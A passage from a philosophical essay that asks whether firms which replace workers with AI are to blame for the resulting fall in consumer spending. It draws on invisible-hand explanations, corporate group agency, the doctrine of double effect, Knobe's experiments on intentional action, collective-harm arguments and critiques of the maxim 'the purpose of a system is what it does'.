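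An invisible-hand explanation can also be convincing but wrong. In 1771 John Millar, a follower of Smith, attributed the end of slavery to the owners' self-interest. As they acquired more slaves and housed them further away, supervision became more expensive, until paying workers was cheaper than coercing them. But state intervention ended slavery, as Tieffenbach (2013) notes in *Invisible-hand explanations*.

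Tieffenbach's doctoral thesis, *Invisible-hand Explanations* (2011), describes a reply from some defenders of such explanations. They hold that an invisible-hand explanation need not identify the actual cause. It can identify a cause that would have produced the same outcome anyway, and so explain why the outcome is hard to avoid. If the twenty managers had secretly agreed to automate, the payoff table would still explain why breaking up their agreement would change nothing, though nobody could tell from the table whether they had agreed.

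### When everyone can foresee the result

Ullmann-Margalit's 1978 definition of the aggregate type of invisible-hand explanation requires that the participants neither intend nor foresee the overall result. Managers who replace staff with AI can no longer easily claim that they didn't foresee the lost demand, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas published their warning about it in March 2026. Under this definition, the layoffs would no longer have an invisible-hand explanation once the managers had read the paper, even though they would be laying off the same people for the same reasons. Tieffenbach reports the philosopher Leo Zaibert's complaint that such a requirement would limit these explanations to societies of fools.

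Merton's classic 1936 article was about "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers, and eventually Merton himself, blurred the difference between "unanticipated" and "unintended", which matters here. Merton's reasons why people fail to anticipate results include ignorance, error and an "imperious immediacy of interest", which means wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider what else will follow. The last of these may describe a manager under pressure to cut costs by the end of the quarter better than ignorance does, and it is a weaker excuse.

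Merton also observed that a public prediction can defeat itself. For example, Marx's forecast that workers would sink deeper into misery encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent it. Warnings about lost demand are unlikely to stop firms from switching, because a manager who believes them still gains $9.3 million by doing so. The warnings could prompt voters and governments, who do not face the same payoffs, to act to prevent the loss.

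Tieffenbach first revises the standard account to allow foresight, as long as the foreseen result is not among people's reasons for acting. In one of her examples, the authorities ask everyone to use less water. Most people ignore the request because they correctly expect others to ignore it too. They all foresee the drought, but none of them intends it. Likewise, the ordinary manager's foresight does not help explain why she switches.

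Curren had already argued that ruling out foresight was too strict. On his account, it is enough that no single person or group foresees the outcome, tries to bring it about and has the power to do so. Sellers in a competitive market, for example, may foresee that the price of beets will rise but be unable to affect it. The ordinary manager may likewise foresee that spending will fall but be unable to affect it, and she is not trying to lower it.

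Once people notice a welcome effect that requires no sacrifice from them, they may begin to want it. Tieffenbach considers this objection when discussing Millar's slave owners. The objection applies less to the layoffs, because most firms would rather keep their customers, but it does apply to a firm strong enough to profit from its rivals' bankruptcy.

### Aiming at the result without acting together

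Tieffenbach also argues that people may even aim at the result. She begins with cases where the result comes about in a way they did not expect. In a fable by La Fontaine, a father tells his sons there is treasure in his field. They dig up the field and find none, but the digging makes the soil so fertile that they grow rich. The sons wanted wealth and got it, though not by carrying out their plan.

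Tieffenbach's final revision does not require even this kind of surprise, because it lets people aim at the outcome as long as they do not see it as something they do together. She bases the revision on the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions, such as driving on the right. Each driver wants to be on the same side as everyone else and keeps right because the others are likely to do so. The drivers intend the convention, but it needs no legislator or agreement, so Tieffenbach counts Lewis's account as an invisible-hand explanation.

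People can take each other closely into account without acting together in this sense. Tieffenbach borrows an example from the philosopher Kay Mathiesen. Bill and Susan hate each other, and each goes to a play to spoil the other's evening. Each goes because the other is going, and both know this, but it would be odd for either to say "we" intend to go. Tieffenbach says the same of two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, the type of game the twenty firms are in.

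Suppose that all twenty managers want to bankrupt their rivals. Each lays off staff to push sales down, knows that the others are doing the same, and has no agreement with them. By Tieffenbach's final definition, the fall in spending still has an invisible-hand explanation, even though all twenty managers have it as their goal. Her definition therefore supports the narrower claim that the harm is not a joint project, but not the view that it is nobody's goal. The managers could use the narrower claim to answer a charge of conspiracy, but they could not deny that they wanted sales to fall.

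The view is easier to defend if it stops at the first revision, which accepts that managers may foresee the harm but denies that they aim at it. Whether the view is true then depends on managers' actual reasons, so evidence could refute it. If internal documents showed that some large firms had cut staff to deprive smaller ones of customers, the view would be false of those firms, even if it were true of the rest.

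Someone outside the firms may want the harm even if no firm does. Nozick points out that people can set up an institution because of the pattern its participants will produce, even though the participants do not see that pattern. He also asks what to say about markets that people maintain partly because of the patterns they produce. A legislature that reads the warnings and rejects an automation tax foresees the fall in spending and could prevent it, but normally does not want it. A central bank that is fighting inflation might. If it leaves interest rates unchanged because the layoffs are already reducing demand, it wants spending to fall.

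### Why people see design anyway

Literature of Liberty quotes the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that when we see things or people in good order, "we instinctively assume" that someone arranged them. Research on how people think about the economy suggests that they have a related habit of explaining large events by the character of individuals.

In *Human foibles or systemic failure* (2010), David Leiser, Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde and Rinat Benita studied how the public explained the financial crisis of 2008–2009. They used questionnaires to ask volunteers in several countries, including France, the United States and Israel, how much various possible causes had contributed. The answers showed two ways of thinking. One blamed the moral and intellectual failings of individuals, and the other treated the economy as a complex system with its own ups and downs. Respondents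 tended to favour the first explanation.

This evidence that people see design where there is none is weaker than it may seem. A banker who greedily sold bad loans for a bonus did not aim to cause a recession, and someone who blames greedy bankers may understand this. Some bankers did behave badly. The respondents were also rating causes that the researchers had listed, so they might have given different explanations in their own words.

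The anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen offer a possible reason for the habit in *Folk-economic beliefs*, a 2018 theoretical article. They ask why people without training in economics so often believe, for example, that one country's gain from trade must be another's loss. They argue that human psychology evolved for exchange in small groups, where people knew their partners and had to watch for cheats. The same instincts respond poorly to a mass market, where outcomes depend on thousands of strangers. On this account, someone who hears that workers have lost and companies have saved money will readily suspect cheating.

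Boyer and Petersen's theory is not specifically about layoffs, and they support it with existing research rather than a new experiment. A simpler explanation may be enough in many cases. Few people have ever seen a payoff table, but they can identify the chief executive who announces the layoffs.

Explaining why people suspect a plan doesn't show that there was no plan. Pigden says the belief that conspiracy theories are superstitious is itself a superstition. If people evolved to watch for cheats, it was presumably because some of their partners cheated. Employers, too, have sometimes made secret agreements at their workers' expense.

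## The view that firms are agents who answer for harm they foresee

One view treats each company as an agent in its own right, with goals that may differ from those of anyone who works there. On this view, a firm that replaces its staff with AI can be to blame for harm it foresees, even if it aims only to lower costs and no single manager deserves much blame. Invisible-hand explanations, by contrast, start from what individuals do and treat a company as a name for some of those people.

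### What makes a company an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known defence of this view. List defines an agent as something that has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act accordingly. At one of the twenty firms, the accounts and sales forecasts represent how things are, and the cost target represents how the firm would like them to be. The firm hires people, lays them off and signs contracts to bring its costs closer to the target.

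This pattern persists when staff or circumstances change. If the manager who proposed the switch to AI resigned, her successor would work from the same accounts towards the same target. If the AI supplier doubled its price, the firm would look for another supplier or keep its staff. An outsider who knew the target and the figures could predict these responses without knowing who worked there.

The definition is undemanding, so List's case that firms are agents relies on the explanatory test that thermostats fail. Economists explain what companies do by treating them as agents that maximise expected profit. List argues that if a science has to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have some reason to believe it has that property. But it is doubtful that economists have to treat firms as agents. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, for instance, suggest thinking of each firm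 as having a single owner who is entitled to its profits, and their results are the same whether the firm or the owner does the maximising.

List and Pettit's other argument concerns how groups form judgements. Suppose that a board of three directors will replace the staff only if the AI system does the work well enough, costs less and is acceptable to customers. The directors judge as follows:

| | Good enough? | Cheaper? | Acceptable to customers? | Replace the staff? |
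|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes the switch, each because they doubt a different condition. But a majority accepts each of the three conditions, so if the board votes on the conditions and follows the result, it will replace the staff. If it votes directly on the switch, it will keep the staff, but it will have accepted all three conditions and rejected what they imply. List describes the same pattern in a court with three judges, and Pettit calls it the discursive dilemma.

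A cleverer voting rule would not help. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, summarises a theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002. No rule can guarantee that a group's judgements are complete and consistent if it must work for any consistent judgements the members may hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' judgements on that question. To be consistent, a group must therefore be ready to hold views that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a mind of its own, at least in the sense that nobody can work out its judgements by adding up those of its members.

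This argument does not apply to the many companies where one person makes the decision, because a single person with consistent judgements never faces the dilemma. If the chief executive of one of the twenty firms decides alone to switch to AI, the claim that the firm also decided depends on the stability of the firm's goals and procedures rather than on the voting paradox.

### Companies and the bond market

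Pettit does not think every collection of people is an agent. He regards the bond market as a mere network of traders, and accepts that commentators are using a metaphor when they say it "punished" a government for its budget. The traders do not have to agree. When one sells a bond because she expects its price to fall, another buys it, and nobody has to reconcile their opinions. But a company must resolve disagreements between its departments. If finance budgets for 50 staff and personnel for 500, someone must settle the number before payday.

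Each of the twenty firms has its own budget and board, but the group does not. In that respect the group is like the bond market, and there is no reason to call it an agent unless some formal test finds a common goal in its behaviour.

List quotes a distinction that the philosopher Virginia Held drew in 1970. If an unorganised collection of people is responsible for something, each of them is responsible, but an organised group's responsibility does not imply that each member is responsible, because the group acts through a decision procedure and not just through its members' separate actions. Any blame for the $280 million fall in spending would therefore have to go to the firms individually, but a firm could be to blame for its own layoffs without everyone who works there being to blame.

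### Are group agents only a useful fiction?

Moen accepts the discursive dilemma but denies that it reveals a group mind, because individuals still control the result, for example by setting the agenda. A chair who wants to replace the staff can have the board vote on the three conditions, and a chair who wants to keep them can call a vote on the switch itself, because the same directors, with the same opinions, will give opposite answers in the two votes.

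Directors can also vote insincerely. Director 1 doubts that customers will accept the AI system, but she knows the other two will outvote her on that point. If she votes that the system is not good enough, though she thinks it is, that condition fails by two votes to one and the staff keep their jobs. To explain the board's decision, one has to know what the directors and the chair wanted. Moen argues that a group mind would add nothing to that explanation, and that talk of what a company wants is at best a useful fiction.

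This is a good objection to the idea that a voting procedure "reflects" on its members' judgements, but less clearly one to group agency itself. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit never claimed that companies act through anything except people. According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), they hold that groups have attitudes we cannot analyse in terms of their members' attitudes, but that good explanations should not posit forces above individuals. List compares a company with a human body. A person needs muscles and a visual cortex to act, but the person is still the one who acts. The comparison is imperfect because a company acts through people, such as department heads, who have their own careers to advance.

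Much of the dispute does not affect whether society should hold companies to account. In another paper, Moen says that we may be right to hold some groups responsible, and disputes only that calling them agents helps to predict and explain what they do. Fourie reports that Manuel Velasquez, who thinks companies have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, also recognises that a legal system can declare that a company must be treated as if it had real intentions. A court could fine a company on either view, but the two sides would still disagree about whether the company bore any blame beyond the fair shares of the people involved.

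### When a company is fit to be blamed

List's main example of blame that no individual could bear is the 1987 sinking of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, and one commentator called the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet no court found anyone responsible to a degree that matched the deaths.

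List warns that disliking the gap between the harm and the blame in such cases does not prove that the company is responsible for the rest. If an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians ends in a stampede, people get hurt and nobody is responsible. To be responsible, a company must therefore meet the same conditions as a person. It must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and be guided by them, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and be free to choose.

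The condition about information is the easiest for the twenty firms to meet. List argues that a company is at least as able as an individual to find out about the side effects of its actions, and any of the firms could read the published layoff model. Moen's point about insincerity complicates this a little, because members who misreport what they think can leave a group with false beliefs. A department head who wants a bigger budget might exaggerate how much an AI system will save, or play down what the layoffs will do to sales. The firm would then foresee less than some of its staff do, but this would be a weak excuse if it had not tried to check.

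Competition pressures the firms to switch but doesn't remove their freedom to refuse. If the other nineteen switch, a firm that keeps its staff ends up $13.3 million a year worse off instead of $4 million. That would be painful, but the firm can still choose it unless the loss would bankrupt it. A firm that could survive only by switching has a much better excuse than one that merely earned more by doing so.

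Whether a firm can make moral judgements depends on how it is organised. A firm whose board considers harm to outsiders, and can reject a profitable plan because of it, probably can. A firm whose procedures admit only cost figures may not be able to. The perverse result would be that a firm could escape blame by having no means of thinking about right and wrong. To prevent this, List would require powerful organisations to show, before they receive a charter or licence, that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible. He argues that nobody should have let the ferry company run ferries if it could not have met that requirement.

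Blaming the firm does not excuse everyone inside it. List thinks individuals may share responsibility if they knowingly carried out the group's decision, authorised it or designed the organisation that made it. At one of the twenty firms, this could include the manager who approved the switch, the directors and shareholders, and the founders. Their individual responsibility does not have to add up to the firm's.

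### What a firm intends when it automates

If a firm can have intentions, we can ask whether it intends the fall in spending or only foresees it. The distinction matters most to defenders of the doctrine of double effect. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a full formulation, in which a harmful plan may be permissible if its end is good, its means are at worst neutral, the agent does not intend the harm, and the harm is in proportion to the good.

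The philosopher Michael Bratman judges what an agent intends by how the agent plans. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday has to work out how to get to the airport, turns down invitations that conflict with the flight, and looks for another flight if the airline cancels the first. Bratman applies this to the two bombers of the textbook contrast, whose victims in his version are children in a school. Only the bomber who aims at the children's deaths has to work out how to make sure that they die and reject a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate them.

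The same questions give a fairly clear result for one of the twenty firms:

| | Does the firm work out how to achieve it? | Does it reject plans that would prevent it? | Does it try again if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower costs** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Staff leaving the payroll** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Former staff having less to spend** | No | No | No |
| **Rivals losing sales** | No | No | No |

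The firm takes people off the payroll as a means of lowering its costs. As with the manager, making the staff poorer is no part of the plan. The firm may well plan for lower consumer spending, for example by ordering less stock. But like someone who packs an umbrella for rain, it is then adapting to the fall in spending, not trying to cause it.

The loss to the firm's own staff is the hardest harm to classify because it follows so closely from the means. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect, Warren Quinn proposed that in such cases the doctrine should condemn some harms even if the agent intends neither the harm nor anything very close to it. His test was whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose. He also thought it worse to exploit people's presence than to remove them as an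 obstacle. By that standard, layoffs are the less serious kind of direct harm, since the firm's purpose would be served just as well if it had never employed those people. The rivals' lost sales are not a direct harm, because they depend on what the former staff decide to stop buying, and the firm's plan does not involve the rivals.

A firm cannot defend the switch just by showing that the harm is a side effect, because the harm must also be in proportion to the good. The firm gains $9.3 million a year by switching, but its rivals lose $13.3 million, and its former staff lose at least $14 million in income if they were spending that much more before. The AI supplier also gets $10 million in revenue, and people who still have jobs pay lower prices. The doctrine provides no method for adding up these gains and losses. If we count only the twenty firms' profits, the switch does more harm than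 good.

Bratman was interested in how people plan, and he claimed less for his distinction than defenders of double effect do. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he notes that one can accept the difference between means and side effects without supposing that it "can bear so much moral weight".

A firm might try to answer for the harm by paying severance for each automated task, an option that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider. Severance reduces what the firm saves and, because former staff spend part of it, also reduces the sales that other firms lose. With the numbers from the model's worked example, a payment of 0.2 per task would cut automation from 68 percent to 49 percent. A payment of 0.7 would replace all the income the workers lose but use up the whole saving, so the firm would automate nothing. One of the twenty firms would have to pay at least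 $14 million a year in full compensation to save $10 million.

### Knobe's chairman

Most people do not use "intentionally" the way Bratman's questions would suggest. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a study of 78 people approached in a Manhattan park. Some of them read a story in which a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment as expected. Of these readers, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

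The other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Only 23 percent of them said he helped the environment intentionally, although his attitude was the same.

Later studies have confirmed the result. Many Labs 2, a replication project published in 2018, repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people, who rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the chairman had acted intentionally. The average rating was about 5.3 when his decision caused harm and 2.2 when it helped.

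John Michael and András Szigeti (2019) found a similar pattern when they asked about groups instead of a chairman. Participants were more willing to say that a group intended a side effect when the side effect was bad. The difference persisted when the researchers made clear that they meant the group itself and not each of its members. Many people would probably also say that a company intentionally destroyed its rivals' sales, though neither study asked about a case like that.

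Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some think people are biased by a desire to blame the chairman and adjust their view of his mind to fit. Two findings count against a simple version of this explanation. Liane Young and colleagues (2006) found the usual pattern in patients whose brain damage had weakened their emotional responses. Knobe also tried a story set in Nazi Germany, in which a businessman knows that a profitable change will break a racist law. Most people said he broke the law intentionally, though presumably few blamed him for it.

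Richard Holton (2010) offered an explanation that fits the Nazi case. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule breaks it intentionally, but someone who knowingly complies with a rule does not necessarily comply intentionally. Edouard Machery (2008) gave an explanation that does not involve morality. He described a customer who wants the largest smoothie, learns that it now costs a dollar more, and buys it anyway. Nearly everyone said that the customer paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the smoothie instead came with a free cup that he did not care about, fewer than half said that he got the cup intentionally. Machery concluded that people see a foreseen cost as something one intentionally accepts to get a benefit. On his account, a firm that switches to AI intentionally gives up $0.7 million of its own sales. It is less obvious that the firm intentionally causes its rivals to lose $13.3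 million, because it does not bear that loss.

None of these explanations requires people to think the chairman was trying to harm the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes acting intentionally from the further intention with which someone acts, and Knobe asked about the former. In follow-up studies, fewer people agreed that the chairman's intention was to harm the environment than that he harmed it intentionally.

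Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* gives an independent reason to distinguish doing something intentionally from intending to do it. Bratman imagines someone who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. If he hits one, he does so intentionally. But he cannot have intended to hit that one in particular, because he was trying just as hard to hit the other, and a rational person does not intend two things he knows to be incompatible.

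The evidence favours the view that Knobe found something about the ordinary meaning of "intentionally", not just a lapse caused by anger, but the question remains open. Either way, the word is a poor guide to a firm's goals. Even if the 82 percent are right about the chairman, he would not look for another way to harm the environment if the programme turned out to be clean.

### Would one firm's restraint change anything?

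A firm might admit that it foresees the harm and reply that the other nineteen will switch anyway, so its own restraint would change nothing. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) made a similar, well-known argument about climate change. He argued that taking a fuel-hungry car for a Sunday drive just for fun is not wrong, because that one drive will not make global warming worse. In his view, the duty to prevent climate harm lies mainly with governments.

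Derek Parfit had tried to answer such arguments in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom used to torture one victim by turning a dial a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns all thousand victims' dials by one step, a change no victim can feel. The victims end up in the same agony as before, yet each torturer can say that he made nobody's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought it absurd that this should excuse them. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm by itself.

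The harm from the layoffs counts even without that principle, because a firm that loses money is worse off whether or not anyone notices. When one of the twenty firms switches, each rival loses $0.7 million, which adds up to $13.3 million. If there were a thousand firms of the same size, each rival would lose only $14,000, which its accountants might never notice, but the total loss to rivals would be almost $14 million. As the number of competitors grows, the harm to each one shrinks towards zero while the total harm rises slightly.

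So the firm's restraint would make a difference. In the model, it would save rivals $13.3 million whether or not they switched too, because their best choice does not depend on what the firm does. The firm can truthfully say that its restraint would prevent only a twentieth of the fall in spending and would cost it $9.3 million. Restraint might achieve less in a real market. The basic model assumes that firms always share the market equally, but a firm with higher costs might lose customers to cheaper rivals and have to lay off its staff after all.

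Some harms do increase in steps. Shelly Kagan (2011) discusses a butcher who orders another 25 chickens after every 25 sold. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, so a customer who does not know which one will do it should expect to cause one extra death on average. Bankruptcies among the twenty firms could work the same way. Suppose again that any firm that loses more than $10 million a year fails. When fourteen firms have switched, the others lose $9.8 million each and survive, but a fifteenth raises their losses to $10.5 million, and the remaining five fail. A firm that considered every number of switching rivals from none to nineteen equally likely would have a one in twenty chance of being the fifteenth, so it should expect to cause 0.25 bankruptcies on average by switching.

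Kagan went further and argued that every case of collective harm must contain such triggers, since steps that each make no difference could not together make one. Julia Nefsky (2011) replied that he had not shown this. Removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does, and some harms may be vague in the same way. Her criticism matters for Parfit's victims, whose pain may have no sharp boundaries. It matters less for lost sales, which one can count in dollars, but it could matter for claims that spending has fallen far enough to count as a slump.

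Kagan's method has another weakness, separate from Nefsky's criticism, because its result depends on what a firm believes its rivals will do. If a firm were certain that all nineteen rivals would switch, it would put its chance of triggering any bankruptcy at zero. Firms that understand the payoffs have good reason to be nearly certain of this, so foresight would leave each one answerable for less expected harm from bankruptcies.

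List discusses a way to assign responsibility that avoids this result. When a group votes by a large majority, no single vote decides the outcome, but it would be odd to say that none of the majority contributed. A more suitable test is whether someone's action was a necessary part of a set of actions that was enough to produce the result. For example, suppose spending falls by at least $200 million if and only if fifteen or more firms switch. When all twenty switch, no single firm is necessary for the fall, but each is a necessary member of some group of fifteen that is enough to cause it. Each firm therefore contributed to the fall, whatever it believed about the others.

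Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases responsibility on participation rather than causation. One of his main examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Each airman could say that the city would have burned without him, but each knowingly took part in a shared plan to burn it, and Kutz holds each accountable for what they did together. His account fits the people inside one of the twenty firms quite well. An engineer who installs the AI system cannot escape all responsibility for the layoffs by pointing out that the firm would have hired another engineer. But the account does not fit the firms as a group, because they have no shared plan, and showing that they had one would require evidence of a secret agreement.

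Sinnott-Armstrong's appeal to governments also makes it harder for firms to excuse themselves by blaming competition. Competition gives each firm a reason to switch, but no reason to oppose a tax that would stop all twenty from switching. Under the $13.3 million tax, no firm would switch, so none would pay it, and each would be $4 million a year better off than if all had switched. A firm that understood this and still lobbied against the tax could not blame its rivals for that decision.

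## The view that competition has a purpose of its own

Managers who say that competition gave them no choice are repeating one of Karl Marx's arguments. Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that capital takes no account of workers' health and lifespan unless society forces it to. He said this does not depend on the individual capitalist's good or bad will, because free competition makes the laws of the system "a coercive force external to him" (quoted in Shmoop's *Das Kapital Society and Class Quotes*). A footnote in the same chapter of *Capital* gives the example of 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood, that petitioned in 1863 for a law to limit children's working hours because competition kept them from doing so voluntarily.

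Many people accept that competition can push firms in a direction none of them chose. Some critics of markets go further and treat that direction as the purpose of competition. On this view, competition exists to produce mass layoffs, and perhaps the slump that follows.

### Coerced or tempted?

Ganz reads the layoff model as Marx's idea in the language of mainstream economics. He grants that Marx predicted a different kind of crisis, and that this one is closer to what worried John Maynard Keynes, since wages are a cost to the firm but also income that workers spend. Ganz also draws on the economist James Crotty, who combined Marx with Keynes. According to Ganz, Crotty saw that firms often spend heavily on a technology they suspect is overhyped because they fear what will happen if their rivals buy it first. *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory* (Crotty, 1993) calls this coerced investment.

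The twenty firms are tempted more than coerced, because each gains $9.3 million by switching to AI even if the other nineteen keep their staff. To see coerced investment, suppose instead that the AI system costs $5 million a year more than it saves. A firm that installs it alone wins $3 million of extra business, which doesn't cover the cost, but a firm that goes without it when all the others have it loses $12 million. Each firm would stay out if it trusted its rivals to stay out, and would buy the system if it did not. A credible promise from its rivals would therefore be enough to keep a firm from buying, whereas each of the original twenty firms would profit by breaking such a promise.

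Ganz thinks an automation tax does not go far enough and wants society to coordinate investment. The layoff model alone does not justify that conclusion, because in the model the tax removes all the excess automation. Crotty's emphasis on uncertainty gives it some support, since a government that cannot tell which investments will pay off cannot easily work out the right tax. But the same uncertainty would also make it hard to plan investment.

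Crotty's later work also suggests that the direction of competition can change. In *Slow Growth, Destructive Competition, and Low Road Labor Relations* (2000), he argues that in the 25 years after the Second World War, large firms in important industries competed in a partly cooperative way, which he calls "corespective", and treated their workers comparatively well, while governments kept demand growing. After governments deregulated markets, competition became cutthroat and firms turned against their workers. As evidence, he cites world economic growth, which averaged 4.9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and 3.0 percent from 1973 to 1992. Much else changed in the 1970s, including the price of oil, so these figures cannot show that the type of competition caused the slowdown. If Crotty is even partly right, though, firms with the same desire for profit can behave very differently under different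 rules.

### Survival without a motive

Marx's capitalist feels the pressure of competition and gives in to it. The economist Armen Alchian argued that the pressure works even if nobody feels it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he imagines thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might praise their foresight. If someone moved the petrol to a different road, the pattern of travel would change even though no traveller had changed course.

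In a market, profit plays the role of petrol. A firm survives if it makes a profit and disappears if it makes losses, whatever reasoning led to the result. In one of Alchian's examples, which resembles the AI layoffs, wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital will still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average surviving firm will use less labour than before. Cheaper AI could have the same effect even if no manager decided to replace anyone.

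Economists have often used this argument to defend the assumption that firms act as if they maximised profits. Alchian himself claimed only that a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners are loafing. He also warned against inferring too much from survival. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, and each pair played until the winner of the first toss lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. A firm that has prospered for decades may likewise have been lucky.

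Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953. Blume and Easley review the attempts to prove it in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) and conclude that it holds only in some economies. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, for example, showed that the rules that give a firm the best chance of surviving are not the ones that maximise its expected profit. A firm that maximises what it expects to pay its owners keeps only limited reserves, so a run of losses can eventually bankrupt it. Blume and Easley found in their own work that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because the most profitable way to run a firm depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms have grown.

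Something similar could happen with AI. If many firms lay off staff, wages may fall, and if they all want the same AI systems, the suppliers may charge more. A firm that had kept its staff might then have the lowest costs. Competition favours low costs, so it favours AI only while AI is cheaper than people.

The filter may also work slowly. Crotty points out that a firm cannot easily leave an industry if its equipment has little value elsewhere. In one study of the American aerospace industry, equipment sold outside the industry fetched only a third of its replacement cost. Firms in such industries may stay for years despite poor profits, because leaving would cost them more.

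### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) named this kind of process "Moloch", and many writers on AI have since adopted the name. It comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which blames the cruelty of modern life on Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander describes competitions in which people can do better at one thing by giving up something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest die out. In the end everyone has made it, so nobody is ahead, but all of them are worse off than at the start. The twenty firms fit this description well. After all of them have switched, each still has a twentieth of the market but earns $4 million a year less.

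Alexander personifies the system as Moloch without claiming that Moloch exists. In a passage excerpted in *Notes From Moloch*, he explains that giving the system a name and a face makes it easier to see how little it resembles an agent. The essay therefore supports the claim that competition has a direction but rejects the claim that anyone or anything is steering it. Andrew Critch's later idea of "robust agent-agnostic processes" similarly describes outcomes that do not depend on which agents take part.

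The claim that those who refuse die out is the weakest part of the argument. It requires competition so fierce that firms must take every advantage they can find. A firm with comfortable profits could keep its staff and survive, though its owners might replace the manager.

### What Stafford Beer meant

People who think competition has a purpose often quote the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. He used it in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*, and he argued that it is pointless to claim that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. In a lecture published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), he called the maxim "bald fact" and a better starting point than assumptions about people's good intentions.

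Taken literally, the maxim would make the $280 million fall in spending as much a purpose of the market as the money that firms save. Beer's own examples suggest that he meant something milder. He lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and had to reach it on a small diesel train full of noisy tourists, with no smoking carriage. He concluded that the railway network's purpose was to discourage him from travelling by rail, and that the train's purpose was to stop him working or smoking on the way. Beer knew this was absurd, but he was illustrating that observers assign purposes to systems, and that a passenger and a railway company will assign different ones.

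Observers also decide what belongs to the system, as a Quality Digest article on the maxim explains. Someone who looks at a single firm and its AI supplier sees a system for saving $10 million a year, while someone who looks at all twenty firms and their customers sees a system for making firms poorer. Both descriptions fit the facts without showing what anyone wants. Beer's maxim is good advice for a consultant whose client keeps citing the company's mission statement, but it cannot be used to distinguish a purpose from a side effect, because everything a system does counts equally.

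### The bus system and the hospital

Alexander criticized the maxim in 2025. He wrote that the New York bus system emits four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but its purpose is to carry passengers. He also wrote that a hospital that cures two thirds of its cancer patients is trying to cure as many as it can. When he searched social media for uses of the maxim, he found that people most often praised it as a great insight. Those who applied it usually picked the effect they liked least and declared it the system's true purpose.

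He answered the many replies to his post in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander, 2025), whose title uses the maxim's initials. The most popular defence was that if a system keeps failing and nobody changes it, it may serve a purpose that people do not admit to. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering but objected that the maxim presents it as the only explanation. In San Francisco, as he understands it, some groups build shelters for homeless people while others stop the police from forcing people to use them. Each group does roughly what it says it does, and their efforts cancel out. Calling them a single system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness would make the situation harder to understand.

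He also proposed judging a supposed purpose by what it predicts. If the hospital's cure rate were about to reach 70 percent and someone suggested lowering it to 66, the hospital would fire that person. But it would probably adopt a cheap and easy way to raise the rate. The assumption that the hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible predicts both reactions.

Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, borrowed a test from the doctrine of double effect: whether the system would choose to do the good without the bad if it could. Alexander liked the test but worried that people within a system might answer it differently. If a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive, the donors would welcome the change but the chief executive would not. This is less of a problem for the twenty firms, because every one of them would take the $10 million saving without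 the lost sales if it could.

Aashish Reddy gave the fullest defence in a comment on Alexander's post. Reddy argued that because the British Civil Service rewards caution, it would be absurd to call rapid innovation its purpose, even if that is the goal of the people in it. Alexander replied that "purpose" and "goal" mean the same thing, and that the Civil Service has bad incentives that get in the way of its purpose.

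Reddy (2025), in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, replied by distinguishing the goals of individuals from the purposes of systems. An institution's founders, leaders and staff may all have different goals, so it is unclear whose should count as its purpose. He suggests judging a system's purpose by the results that follow from how it rewards people. The hospital fails to cure everyone because cancer is hard to cure, so that failure is not evidence of its purpose. But the Civil Service could get different results by changing what it rewards.

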